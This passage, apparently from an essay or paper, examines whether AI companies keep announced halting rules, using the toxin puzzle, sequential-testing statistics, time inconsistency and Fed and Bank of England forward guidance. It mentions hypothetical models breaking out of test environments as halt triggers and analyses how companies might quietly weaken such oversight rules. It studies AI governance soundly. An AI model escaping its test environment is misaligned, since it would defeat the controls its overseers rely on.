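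Suppose this argument is right in one case in four, and that a committee under pressure always accepts it when it is right and half the time when it is wrong. If the members are persuaded, the argument has only a 40% chance of being right, and halting is worth 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 15 = 7. They should therefore halt, and they can see why without relying on the authority of the January decision, as long as they know how committees like theirs behave under pressure.

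But temptation can also affect people's beliefs about their own reliability. By her second glass, the drinker may be sure that she is thinking clearly. If Monday's resolution counts only as evidence and she now sincerely discounts it, Hedden can criticise her for misjudging her evidence but not for breaking her resolution. Bales and Handfield (2021) describe the resulting puzzle, in which an act looks rational given a person's beliefs and desires but irrational given their resolution. They point out that the puzzle is common because temptation often shifts judgement.

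### A plan with nothing left to gain

Testing whether a decision can have authority of its own requires a case in which the decision is no evidence about what is best. Gregory Kavka devised one in 1983. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness but no lasting harm. An accurate machine checks the intention at midnight, and the money arrives in the morning, before the time to drink. By the afternoon, a person either has the money or doesn't, and drinking would only make her ill. A rational person will therefore not drink. Since she can foresee this at midnight, it seems that she cannot intend to drink, and so she misses out on the million dollars, even though she would gladly have been ill for a day to get it.

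Edward McClennen, in an answer Bratman quotes at length, recommends being a "resolute" chooser. The resolute chooser forms the intention at midnight and drinks in the afternoon, because a policy of carrying out such plans has better results than abandoning them. McClennen describes the puzzle as a coordination problem between a person's evening self and afternoon self. He thought Bratman should agree, since Bratman also defends habits by their long-run benefits.

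Bratman refused to extend his defence of habits to this case. By the afternoon drinking is obviously silly, and to drink anyway would be habit-worship. He attributed to McClennen a theory without this limit, though McClennen later disputed the description. Bratman suggested that the unlimited theory might suit engineers who design a machine that makes plans. They choose its general strategies by their overall results and do not have to act that afternoon. The same could be true of a board that writes a release rule for its managers. Smart aimed his accusation of rule-worship at someone who justifies a rule by its results and then has to justify following it when doing so plainly gives worse results.

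Holton is less certain. He thinks the person should not drink if she reconsiders in the afternoon, but he finds it harder to say whether she should reconsider. Her intention no longer serves a purpose, which is a reason to reconsider, but her wish to avoid being ill is what the intention was meant to overcome. If such offers were common and people depended on them to live, parents would train their children never to reconsider, and Holton thinks the resulting habits would seem perfectly rational. But a person cannot adopt this policy once she recognises the puzzle, because by then she is already reconsidering.

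Holton's lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009) state two principles that one might draw from cases like this. The weak principle is that I shouldn't form an intention that I believe I should later reconsider and revise. The strong one is that I shouldn't form an intention that I believe I should revise *if* I were to reconsider it. On Monday the drinker may expect that, if she reconsidered her resolution at the party, she would have good reason to change her mind. The strong principle would then forbid the resolution, while the weak one would allow it provided that she ought not to reconsider it at the party. In January, a committee that expects to find good reasons for a release in June faces the same choice between principles.

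Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises McClennen's answer and a related proposal by David Gauthier. Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, concludes that it is irrational to intend to do what one knows will be irrational. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) argues that the most popular approach fails. That approach ties what a person can intend to what it would be rational for her to do.

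Most alarm criteria can be defended without settling this dispute. The toxin drinker gains nothing by drinking, whereas a committee that halts after a break-out reduces the danger, even if its members would rather not make the sacrifice. The puzzle becomes relevant if a company adopts a criterion for the benefits of announcing it, such as customers' trust, and receives them before the trigger occurs. If a halt would then avert too little harm to justify the sacrifice, the company is in the same position as the toxin drinker in the afternoon. Economists call this time inconsistency, since the plan was best when made but is no longer preferred, although nothing unforeseen has happened. A company may also owe something to the people who relied on its announcement, which has no counterpart in Kavka's story.

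### Sorting reasons by kind

Together, Holton and Raz suggest that a reason may reopen a rule if the rule left reasons of that kind open, but not if people adopted the rule to exclude them. Holton comes close to saying this in a footnote. He adds that a person who becomes convinced that her resolution rested on a false premise may drop it without being weak-willed, even if her conviction is unreasonable. This does not apply if the conviction is only a rationalisation produced by the desires that the resolution was supposed to defeat.

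The drinker fails by this standard if she gives in because the bottle is good. If she learns that the third glass is alcohol-free, she can drink it without breaking her resolution, which was about alcohol. The patient may stop his drug because of his liver, but perhaps not because of nausea that his doctor had told him to expect in the second month. The committee may reconsider if an engineer discovers that someone misread the logs and no model left its test environment, but not because it doesn't want to waste the money spent on advertising.

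The standard is only as reliable as the record of what a rule was for. Members can describe the kind of reason the rule excluded broadly, as "commercial considerations", or narrowly, as "the ordinary costs of a late release", and in June they will be tempted to choose whichever description suits them. If the January minutes don't record the rule's purpose, the next best evidence is what the members knew at the time. If the committee knew the release date when it adopted the rule, it can hardly claim in June that it had not thought about delay.

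Raz and Holton also disagree about very strong reasons. For Raz, an excluded reason stays excluded however strong it is, while Holton would let the thirsty woman drink because her thirst is far worse than she had imagined. One can combine their views by saying that a rule excludes reasons of a certain kind only up to roughly the strength people foresaw. The patient who expected nausea but is vomiting blood should call his doctor. Likewise, a delay that would bankrupt the company can justify reopening the decision when one that would spoil its quarter would not, though the claim of bankruptcy needs evidence from the accounts.

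Competition is the hardest case for the standard, because the news that a rival is about to release a similar model can support either kind of reason for reopening the decision. One reason is that the company will lose sales. The committee knew about that in January, and the rule would be useless if it did not exclude it. The other is that a halt would now prevent less harm, which is an empirical question the rule may well have left open. The two are hard to separate because the person who raises the news in June usually wants the sales as well.

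Separating the two reasons at least shows how much evidence the second one needs. On the figures above, with the danger at 5%, a halt stops being worthwhile only if it would avert less than a fifth of the possible loss. If the committee expected in January that a halt would avert half, the rival's release must remove more than three-fifths of that benefit to make the halt not worthwhile. Showing this would take some evidence about what the rival's model can do, when it will come out and whether the rival might also be persuaded to wait. A vague remark that others will go ahead anyway is not enough.

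The committee could instead exclude the whole subject of competition, accepting that it will sometimes halt for little benefit. Whether this is wise depends on how often the argument is right and how badly people judge it under pressure. If the argument is right in one case in four, as before, a committee that always halts gains an average of 0.25 × (−5) + 0.75 × 15 = 10 each time the trigger occurs. A committee that hears the argument and acts on it whenever persuaded gains only about 5.6. To do better than the strict rule, it would have to accept the argument in fewer than one in nine of the cases where it is wrong. But if the argument is right in three cases out of four, always halting gains nothing on average, while hearing the argument gains about 1.9 even with the same poor judgement.

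Nobody knows the real frequencies, so the calculation cannot settle which rule a company should adopt. It shows that excluding competition as a reason can be sensible even though it is sometimes a good one. It also suggests a compromise for the cases in between. The members could allow the argument but have someone with no stake in the release judge it, as the drinker might ask a sober friend. Liberman's objection has less force here because the friend has not been drinking.

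The standard treats tightening a rule differently from relaxing it. The committee adopted its rule to resist pressure to release, so a member who proposes in June to extend the halt from three months to six is not giving in to that pressure. The same is true of the stricter requirements OpenAI announced in August 2026. Fear can also distort judgement, as when a patient reads an alarming story and wants to stop a drug that is working. His plan can exclude that reaction if he and his doctor made it partly to guard against panic. A committee that wants the same protection should say so in January, because a rule adopted only to resist commercial pressure does not exclude fear.

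## Rules that give way when they are met

A company can have a respectable reason each time it changes a rule and still never act on the rule. People who rely on the rule therefore need to know both what it requires and how often the company changes it. The *effective rule* is the stated criterion together with the revision policy. If a company has a rule to halt when a model breaks out of its test environment, but responds to four break-outs in five by narrowing the definition of a break-out, its effective rule is to halt after one break-out in five.

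If the company raises the bar with probability r each time a model reaches it, and halts otherwise, the chance that it has not halted after n such occasions is r to the power n. With r = 0.8, the chance of no halt after five occasions is about 33%. With r = 0.5, it is about 3%, and with r = 1 the company never halts.

The calculation assumes that r is the same on every occasion and that no decision affects the next, but neither assumption is likely to hold. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the company always raises the bar and a 50% chance that it does so 60% of the time. For them, the probability that it raises the bar the first time is still 0.8, but the probability of five occasions without a halt is now 54%. If all five pass without a halt, they should be about 93% sure that the company always raises the bar. Precedent has a similar effect, because a committee that has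 once excused a break-out because the testers left an opening will find that excuse easier to accept again. Public criticism may instead make a second revision harder than the first.

If the bar measures danger at all, r ought to fall, because a model that reaches the raised bar is more worrying than one that reached only the old bar. A company that is as ready to make its fifth revision as its first either ignores this or no longer believes the bar measures danger.

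### How far the likeness to an unfalsifiable theory goes

Popper complained that an unfalsifiable theory excludes no observation. Similarly, a rule that the company always revises when a model reaches the bar excludes no conduct, because the company can carry on no matter what its models do. An outsider who learns that a model has reached the bar learns nothing about whether the company will halt. Popper also thought that some theories were more testable than others, and a rule with an r of 0.8 still has some content.

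An empty rule is harder to detect than an empty theory. A critic can ask an astrologer what observation would refute his theory, and his answer, or his failure to give one, is evidence. A company asked what would make it halt can always cite the event its current rule specifies, so the critic has to estimate r from what the company has done, and that record is usually short. If r is 0.8, a company whose rule is met three times has about an even chance of raising the bar every time, so three revisions are poor evidence that it would never halt.

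The revisions may also all be correct. Suppose the riverside council moves its evacuation line from four metres to five and then to six, because each time the river reached the line the low streets stayed dry. Nobody would have gained anything by leaving. This defence is better than any the astrologer has, but it is weaker than it looks. If the low streets flood one time in five, there is a 33% chance that they will stay dry five times in a row, so the council should not treat such a run as proof of safety when it could easily be luck. And if the council did misjudge the river five times, always in the same direction, the residents have little reason to trust the sixth line.

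A rule that never leads to a halt can still do some good. If the company investigates every break-out and adds a few safeguards before revising the definition, its effective rule is "investigate after a break-out", which is worth having. The harm comes from publishing a stricter rule than the one it follows, because people rely on the published rule. A legislator who believes that companies will halt may not write a law, just as a resident who believes that the council will order her out in time may not move her furniture upstairs.

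### Looking at the evidence more than once

Statisticians have studied a related problem in medical trials. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. If they test a useless drug once, they have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it works. That chance rises if they test the results after each new batch of patients and plan to stop as soon as they find significance. In 1969 Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated that five equally spaced tests on the accumulating data raise it to about 14%. Five tests on separate sets of patients would raise it to 23%. The figure is lower for accumulating data because each test reuses the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

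The same arithmetic applies to a company that has rightly halted if its committee votes every week on whether to resume. If each vote has a 5% chance of wrongly ending the halt, the chance that at least one of five votes does so is up to 23%, and somewhat less if the members mostly repeat their earlier reasoning. The side that wants to resume needs to win only once, because a vote to stay halted holds for just a week and a vote to release a model may be impossible to undo.

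Trials can allow for repeated testing if the researchers plan it. Under a design that Stuart Pocock published in 1977, researchers who intend to test five times require a result at about the 1.6% level each time, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a design that is extremely strict at the early tests and close to the ordinary standard at the last. Researchers can also plan to enlarge a trial or drop one of the treatments partway through. They write the conditions into the protocol before the trial starts, and often an independent committee examines the interim results without showing them to the people running the trial.

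A company could copy most of this. It could specify how many times it may review a halt, on what grounds and before which outsiders, and require a stronger argument at each review than it would for a single review. Its published rule would then include its revision policy, so outsiders would not have to guess r.

Many Bayesian statisticians, who measure evidence by how much it should change a person's probabilities, reject the reasoning behind these corrections. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times and tails three times. If the experimenter had planned to toss it twelve times, a fair coin would give at least nine heads 7.3% of the time, so the result is not significant. If she had planned to toss it until the third tail, a fair coin would give at least nine heads only 3.3% of the time, so the same result is significant. These statisticians find this absurd because, whatever the coin's bias,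 that exact sequence of tosses has the same probability under both plans, so the experimenter's plan for when to stop cannot change what the tosses show about the coin.

If this is right, a committee does nothing wrong by looking at the evidence every week. For a safe model, the chance that the evidence ever becomes twenty times as probable assuming danger as assuming safety is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. A company could therefore set its threshold at twenty and check constantly.

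The guarantee holds only if the threshold stays fixed. If the company raises it to forty when the evidence reaches twenty, to eighty when the evidence reaches forty, and so on, it will never call a halt, even if the model is dangerous and the evidence keeps mounting. The Bayesian reply, which defends continuing to collect evidence, doesn't extend to repeatedly changing how much evidence is required.

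Reporting only part of what a search found can mislead, on Bayesian principles as much as on any others. Suppose a committee considers ten excuses for a break-out, and each has an independent 10% chance of looking convincing although it is wrong. The committee will find at least one convincing excuse 65% of the time. An outsider who hears only that one needs to know about the other nine, because the search made it likely that she would hear something convincing.

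### Costs that rise on schedule

Some revisions are predictable on the day a company adopts its rule. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who plans his spending over several years will stick to the plan if he can reconsider it later, even when his income and desires turn out as he expected. Strotz concluded that he generally won't, because people may give less weight to a pleasure because it is some time away, as well as because of its date. How much someone cares about the champagne he will drink on his birthday may depend partly on the date, which is fixed, and partly on how soon it is, which changes every day.

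Strotz proved that people who discount the future by its distance from the present will keep to their plans on reconsideration only if they discount at a constant rate. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as it is in 1957. Strotz thought there was nothing obviously irrational about overturning one's own plans, provided that the person takes this tendency into account. They can commit themselves in advance by arranging a penalty or by removing options, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Or they can accept that they will not follow the best plan and choose one that they will follow.

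Suppose an alarm criterion would require a company to halt next year, at a cost of 20, to avert an expected loss of 25 later still. The company gives full weight to the current quarter and half weight to everything after it. This year, when both are in the future, it compares a cost of 10 with a benefit of 12.5 and resolves to halt. When the trigger occurs, the cost is immediate and counts as 20, while the benefit is still in the future and counts as 12.5, so the company does not halt. It has learned nothing new, and anyone who knew how it weighed the future could have predicted the change.

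Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even people who weigh the future consistently can face the same difficulty. Their example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the dams. It would have done better if it could have bound itself to build none, because then nobody would have moved in. The government goes wrong because the houses are already there when it decides about the dams, and it cannot take into account how the expectation of dams affected the decision to build the houses. It does so without misjudging the river or neglecting the future.

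Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if each decision is the best one available when it is made, given that later decisions will be made in the same way. The policy with the best overall results is often inconsistent in this sense, because it requires someone to do what is no longer best at the time. In their main example, a government that chooses the best inflation rate each year ends up with high inflation and no less unemployment, because people have come to expect the inflation. The background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize in economics presents this time consistency problem as the key insight of their article.

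A company with an alarm criterion can be in the government's position. Suppose a halt would cost it 10 now but 40 by the time any of its models could break out, because customers will have built their businesses on its product. If a model breaks out, a halt will avert an expected loss of 25. The company puts the chance of a break-out at one in two. If it announces a rule that it will halt, and customers and regulators believe it, their trust is immediately worth 15 to the company.

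If the company announces the rule and keeps it, it gains 15 from customers' trust but has an even chance of losing 15 on a halt that costs more than it saves. On average, it ends up 7.5 better off than if it had announced nothing. But if a model breaks out, the company already has the trust, and halting would leave it 15 worse off than carrying on. It will therefore carry on, unless breaking its word would lose it future trust worth more than 15. Customers who can work this out will not believe the announcement, so because the company is free to change its mind, it misses out on their trust and the average gain of 7.5.

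Suppose that the customers did believe the announcement, a model has broken out, and the company defends its decision to carry on by saying that costs have changed. The formula for an action threshold supports this defence. A halt would avert half of a possible loss of 1,000, so a rise in its cost from 10 to 40 raises the threshold from 2% to 8%, which is above the company's 5% estimate of the danger. But the company already expected the cost to be 40 when it announced the rule. If it allowed for that cost in the rule, nothing relevant has changed since. If it left the cost out, it told people that it would halt when it had reason to think that it would not.

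The excuse therefore covers only the part of the rise that the company could not have foreseen. If the company had expected a halt to cost 40 and then found it would cost 60, it could cite the extra 20. Likewise, it could cite a rival only if the rival was closer than the company had reason to expect.

A foreseen cost still matters when the company decides what to do, because a halt costs 40 whether or not anyone saw it coming. But the company cannot excuse its failure to prepare. Suppose it could have spent 3 on contracts that let it suspend its service, limiting the cost of a halt to 20. After a break-out, a halt would then have been worth 5, so the company would have wanted to keep its promise and customers would have had reason to believe it. The arrangement would have been worth 15 + 0.5 × 5 − 3 = 14.5, nearly twice as much as a promise that the company would have had to keep against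 its interests.

### Escape clauses

Binding oneself completely is dangerous if something unforeseen may happen. An escape clause is meant to reduce this danger while keeping the benefits of a rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can prescribe different conduct in different circumstances. "No flood relief, period" is a rule, but so is a plan that sets out in advance how the response will vary with the situation, because it constrains the people who will later have to decide.

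The economist Susanne Lohmann studied a different kind of escape clause in a 1992 article on monetary policy. In her model, a government hands control of inflation to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can still overrule him if it accepts a penalty. Without a penalty, the government would overrule him whenever it liked, and nobody would expect low inflation. If the government couldn't overrule him at all, he would stick to his policy even in a severe slump. Lohmann showed that an intermediate penalty is better than either extreme. The government then leaves the banker alone in ordinary times. In a crisis, he knows it would accept the penalty, so he gives way just far enough to avoid being overruled.

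A clause of this kind would let the company set the rule aside after a break-out if it paid a penalty of, say, 30. When a halt costs 40 and averts 25, setting the rule aside saves only 15, less than the penalty, so the company halts. If an emergency raised the cost of a halt to 100, setting the rule aside would save 75, so the company would pay the penalty and carry on. Nobody has to list the possible emergencies in advance or decide whether one has occurred. The penalty could be a fine, a long delay before the next release, or an obligation to publish the full evidence and submit to an outside investigation.

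But a company's willingness to pay a penalty shows how much it wants to carry on, which may have little to do with whether it should. Lohmann's government shares the public's aims, so its willingness to pay is a sign that the public would benefit. A company that bears only a tenth of the possible loss will pay the penalty in many cases where the public would want it to halt. A penalty is therefore better at stopping a company from dropping its rule for a small advantage than for a fortune, and a fortune is most likely to be at stake when the company's models are most capable.

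The alternative is to write down the conditions under which the rule lapses. This works only if those conditions don't hold every time the company is tempted to proceed. A clause that lets a company proceed "if circumstances have materially changed" covers every case in which it would like to proceed, so adding it has the same effect as an r of 1. A clause that applies only if an outside body certifies that a hospital system would fail without the model leaves the rule with nearly all its content. Stating the conditions openly will make people trust the rule less than they would have trusted an unconditional promise, but the rule they trust will be the one the company intends to follow.

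### The case for discretion

Some people would rather have no rule and let the committee decide each case on its merits. Fischer (1988) recounts that this position seemed unbeatable until 1977, because a policy maker with discretion could always do what a good rule would have prescribed, and could do better when the rule was wrong. Kydland and Prescott answered that people adjust to what they expect the policy maker to do, so having discretion changes the situation he faces.

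They acknowledge that their answer has limits. Choosing the best action at each moment is a sound policy in a "game against nature", where the outcome doesn't depend on what anyone expects the decision-maker to do later. A commentator who says a certain event would worry her is close to this situation if nobody relies on her worry. She has little to gain from binding herself unless she has reason to distrust her later judgement. An AI company is in a different position because customers, employees, rivals and legislators all act on what they expect it to do.

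There is also more reason to rely on discretion when people understand a danger poorly. A rule is only as good as its trigger, and many early milestones for AI turned out to be far too easy. The faster people's understanding of a danger is changing, the more harm they will do by following an old rule. But rules are most useful when the people who must apply them are under strong and predictable pressure. AI companies face both rapidly changing understanding and this kind of pressure, so the choice between rules and discretion cannot be settled in general. Central banks have dealt with the same combination, and have left a much better record of what they promised, expected and did.

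### The Fed's 6.5%

Central banks influence the economy mainly by setting short-term interest rates. Low rates encourage people to borrow and spend, which creates jobs but may raise inflation. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, cut its rate almost to zero and could hardly cut it further. It could still try to influence longer-term rates by promising to keep the short-term rate low, a practice called forward guidance. The promise would work only if people believed it, so the Fed had the problem that Kydland and Prescott described.

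The Federal Reserve first tied its promise of low interest rates to dates. In September 2012 it expected rates to stay exceptionally low at least until mid-2015. In December it replaced the date with a condition, saying it expected its rate to stay near zero "at least as long as" unemployment was above 6.5%, provided that it projected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and that people's long-term expectations of inflation remained stable (Federal Reserve, 2012). It would also consider other information. Appelbaum (2012), in *Fed ties rates to joblessness; 6.5% is target*, reported that the Fed had never before published such a specific economic objective. Unemployment had been 7.7% in November, according to Total Investor's *Fed to Hold Rates Down Until Jobless Rate Is Below 6.5%* (2012).

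The Fed promised only that it would not raise rates *before* unemployment fell to 6.5%. Once that happened, it could wait as long as it liked without breaking its word. A company that has promised to halt when an alarm criterion is met, however, would break its word by continuing.

Unemployment fell sooner than the Fed had expected. In December 2012 the Fed had described its 6.5% unemployment threshold as consistent with its earlier guidance about mid-2015, but by February 2014 unemployment was already 6.7%, and ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Links Rate Outlook to Range of Data; Drops 6.5% Jobless Threshold* (2014) described the guidance as "fast becoming obsolete". The Fed had begun to prepare people for this in January, when it said it would probably keep interest rates near zero until "well past" the time unemployment fell below 6.5%, especially if inflation stayed under 2% (Federal Reserve, 2014).

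In March 2014 the Federal Reserve dropped the number and said it would instead assess progress towards full employment and 2% inflation, using "a wide range of information" (Federal Reserve, 2014). It said that its intentions had not changed, and Janet Yellen, its chair, explained that the new wording reflected changed conditions (Federal Reserve, *Chair Yellen's Press Conference*, 2014). The minutes record that all the voting members thought it was time to replace the thresholds, and that almost all wanted the new guidance to be qualitative (Fox Business, *Excerpt on policy from March 18-19 FOMC minutes*).

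Some independent evidence supports the Federal Reserve's claim that its intentions had not changed when it replaced a number with a phrase. Such evidence matters because the claim is easy to make. In projections that the Fed published in December 2012, 13 of its 19 policy makers thought that the right time for the first increase would be 2015. The first increase came in December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%. The Fed acted about when most of its policy makers had originally expected to, although unemployment had fallen past the 6.5% threshold more than a year and a half earlier. This suggests that they had been following something other than the unemployment rate, and that 6.5% was a poor proxy for it. Raising rates later than the threshold suggested mattered less to borrowers who had relied on the promise than raising them earlier would have, since they had hoped that rates would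 stay low.

Narayana Kocherlakota, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cast the only vote against the change. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting* (2014), he argued that the numerical guidance had been highly effective in shaping market expectations, and that the vague replacement would create uncertainty and hold back the economy. With inflation near 1%, he also thought the new guidance weakened the Fed's commitment to its 2% target. He would have moved the unemployment threshold to 5.5% and lowered the limit on projected inflation to 2.25%, with an "explicit escape clause" for risks to financial stability.

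Kocherlakota thus accepted changing the threshold as the economy approached it, but objected to having none. Unlike the qualitative guidance, his proposal would have given outsiders a figure, so they could have seen exactly how far the Fed had moved and held it to the new threshold. If the Fed had moved again a year later, they could have learned something about the Fed's r. The Fed's defenders could answer that a second number might soon have proved as misleading as the first, and that each correction would have made the next number less believable.

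### The Bank of England's 7%

The Bank of England adopted a similar rule in August 2013. Its Monetary Policy Committee said it intended not to raise its main interest rate, Bank Rate, above 0.5% at least until unemployment fell from 7.8% to 7%. Mainly Macro's *The MPC's Forward Guidance* (2013) described the move as catching up with the Fed, with an extra caveat about financial stability.

The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains the design. The committee wanted to keep interest rates low until the economy had used up much of its spare capacity, meaning the workers and equipment that firms could put to use without driving up inflation. Nobody can measure spare capacity directly, so the committee chose unemployment as its indicator because people understand it and statisticians seldom revise it by much. Bank staff estimated that the lowest unemployment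 rate compatible with stable inflation over the medium term was about 6.5%. The committee expected to start withdrawing support before unemployment got that low, so it chose a figure between 6.5% and the unemployment rate at the time.

The Bank called 7% a "threshold" and expressly not a "trigger". When unemployment reached it, the Monetary Policy Committee would reassess the economy, and might or might not raise rates. There were also three escape clauses, which the Bank called knockouts. The promise would lapse if the committee thought inflation was more likely than not to be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months, if people's medium-term expectations of inflation moved away from the target, or if a separate committee judged that low rates were endangering the financial system in a way that regulators could not contain. The two committees were only partly separate, because Carney chaired both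 and some of his deputies sat on both. The clause on projected inflation lacked even that separation, since it depended on the Monetary Policy Committee's own forecast.

The knockouts may have made the promise less effective. Market interest rates rose in the weeks after the announcement, although the guidance should have held them down. In its September minutes, the Bank of England (2013) attributed this to American rates and good economic news, but it also considered that investors might have found the knockouts stricter than expected.

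Carney (2013), in a letter to the finance minister, called 7% "merely a 'way station'" and said unemployment was as likely to reach it after the third quarter of 2016 as before. Unemployment reached that level in about six months. City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* reported that in November the Bank brought forward its expected date by 18 months. By February 2014 the latest figure was 7.1%, and the Bank of England (2014) later confirmed that unemployment had fallen below 7% that month, so the original guidance "ceased to apply".

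The committee had already announced what would follow. According to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014), the economy still had spare capacity worth 1% to 1.5% of national output, and the committee would try to use it up over the next two to three years. Interest rates would rise only gradually and settle well below their pre-crisis average of 5%. Markit, a financial data company, counted some 18 indicators in place of the single one. Its *Bank of England sets out expected course for interest rates* (2014) noted that this gave the Bank a lot of flexibility, and that a single indicator could be a "hostage to fortune". In *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance*, Johnstone (2014) reported that analysts found the new policy confusing.

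The Bank kept its promise to reassess the economy at 7% unemployment, doing so slightly early and publishing the result. But the Bank of England (2013) noted in its November minutes that most forecasters in a Reuters survey expected a rate rise within two quarters of unemployment reaching 7%. The Bank's next rate change was a cut, in August 2016, and it did not raise the rate until November 2017.

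The Bank also revised the factual claim behind its threshold, and at a convenient moment. Its staff lowered their estimate of the sustainable unemployment rate from about 6.5% to between 6% and 6.5% because long-term unemployment had fallen unusually fast. An unemployment rate near 7% therefore indicated more spare capacity than they had thought. The conclusion that there was spare capacity did not depend heavily on the revision, since unemployment, at 7.1%, was above the old estimate too. Inflation had also dropped to the 2% target sooner than the Bank expected, but this is weaker evidence of spare capacity than it seems, because the Bank attributed most of the drop to one-off price movements.

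The committee is more open to criticism over productivity, because it had foreseen what might happen. Output per worker had been weak since the crisis, and nobody knew whether it would recover. Carney wrote in his letter that if it recovered quickly, unemployment would fall slowly and rates would stay low for longer, and that "the opposite is also true". Productivity stayed weak, firms produced more by hiring more people, and unemployment plunged. By the letter's logic, this was a reason to raise rates sooner, and the committee could not excuse itself by calling the weak productivity a surprise. Its better defence is that inflation was lower than it had expected, a possibility the letter did not address. British inflation fell to about zero in 2015, which supports this defence, though cheaper oil had much to do with the fall.

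Neither central bank's conduct is enough to establish an r, because each reached its threshold only once. Outsiders could still form a fair idea of the effective rules. Both banks published forecasts before unemployment reached the threshold, so anyone could measure how wrong the forecasts were, and both published minutes and the names of dissenters. Their committees also decide on rates many times a year, so observers can compare a long series of decisions with the stated reasons. An AI company may face its trigger only once or twice in a decade. Unless it publishes its expectations beforehand, outsiders will have little except the wording of the rule to help them judge whether it will halt the next time.

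## What is owed when a criterion has been announced

The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England announced their thresholds because they wanted people to act on them. A household that borrowed because of the 7% rule had an interest in whether the Bank kept to it. Someone who drops an announced criterion may let herself down, as she might by dropping a private resolution, and may also owe something to the people who heard it. What she owes them depends on the kind of statement she made.

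### Predictions, intentions and promises

Suppose a resident of the riverside town has no car and asks the council how she would get out in a flood. An official might make a prediction ("I expect we'd send a bus at four metres"), state an intention ("We plan to send a bus") or make a promise ("We'll send a bus. You have our word").

If the official only predicted that a bus would come, he owes her honesty and reasonable care. If no bus comes, he was mistaken and she may trust his forecasts less, but he has not wronged her. If the council declared that it intended to run the bus, it owes her more, because it controls the bus and knows that she may depend on it. It should tell her about any change of plan while she can still arrange a lift. If the council promised to run the bus, a warning is not enough, and it must run the bus unless she releases it from the promise.

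The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains such claims by the expectations that people create in one another. *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee, 2010) reproduces one of his principles, which forbids a person to manipulate someone into doing something by leading her to expect something in return that he doesn't intend to give, if he can foresee that she will suffer a significant loss. A company would violate this principle if it announced a halting rule it didn't mean to keep, to win over a hospital that would otherwise have refused its models, and could foresee that the hospital would suffer a significant loss.

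Other principles apply to people who meant what they said. According to Pomona College's course notes *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), these let a speaker who changes his mind warn the other person or compensate her. Only Principle F requires him to do what he led her to expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Principle F applies if A deliberately leads B to expect that he will do something, knows that B wants to be assured of it, and aims to give her that assurance, and if both of them know all this. A must then do it unless B consents to his not doing it or he has a special justification.

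Principle F does not require B to have acted on the assurance. In one of Scanlon's examples, a man asks someone to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He wants the assurance, though he would have acted the same without it. Judith Jarvis Thomson gives a more demanding account, in which a promise is an invitation to rely on the speaker, and breaking it wrongs the other person only if they suffer a loss. The difference matters for AI companies because few members of the public have changed their plans because of a safety framework. A critic using Thomson's account has to find someone who did so and lost by it, while on Scanlon's it may be enough that people wanted to know that a company would stop and that the company set out to assure them.

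### Is assurance enough?

Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, argues that Principle F binds people who never promised anything. In his example, Jacob's father is afraid that his son will enlist in a war. Instead of promising not to, Jacob explains why he has no wish to go. He objects to his country's conduct, gets shin splints, has fallen in love and has made plans for university. His father stops worrying. Then the relationship ends, Jacob comes to think the enemy is worse, he learns of boots that would protect his legs, and he prepares to enlist. He deliberately gave his father an assurance his father wanted, so Principle F seems to apply. But Lewinsohn thinks Jacob does not owe it to his father to stay at home, although he would if he had promised.

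A defender of Scanlon might answer that Jacob never led his father to expect him to stay even if his own reasons changed. Lewinsohn answers this reply with a second case. Jonah's father fears that his son will go to a secular college, and Jonah tells him that a rabbi has declared this forbidden without a parent's consent. The father can now expect Jonah to stay away whatever Jonah comes to prefer, unless the father consents. The rabbi turns out to have misread the law, and Jonah enrols, but he has still broken no promise.

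Companies can reassure people in the way Jacob does. A company might say that it would halt after a break-out because a disaster would ruin the company. Its listeners can then expect a halt for as long as that reason holds, but on Lewinsohn's view they have no claim to one if the reason lapses. His argument is only about whether Jacob must stay at home. Jacob could still have a weaker duty to tell his father before he leaves, and a company whose reasons have changed could have the same duty to its listeners.

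The main rival to Scanlon's account grounds promising in a social practice. John Rawls compared such practices to baseball, in which nobody can hit a home run without the rules that define one. People who make promises benefit from a practice that exists because others keep their word, so anyone who breaks a promise free-rides on them. Scanlon objected, as van Roojen explains in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, that everybody who upholds the practice would then have an equal grievance, whereas we think that the person who received the promise has a special one. She is the one who can demand performance, an apology and reparation.

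In *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003), Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace combined Scanlon's account with the practice account because they thought Scanlon's was circular. B expects A to perform because A is obliged to, but under Principle F, A is obliged only if B already expects it. A practice of keeping promises gives B a separate reason for her expectation. Van Roojen replies that Scanlon doesn't need this help, and that the practice account has a similar problem because it cannot explain how the first promises bound anyone. The circularity is less troubling for companies, because people can also base their expectations on a company's record or on the fines it would face.

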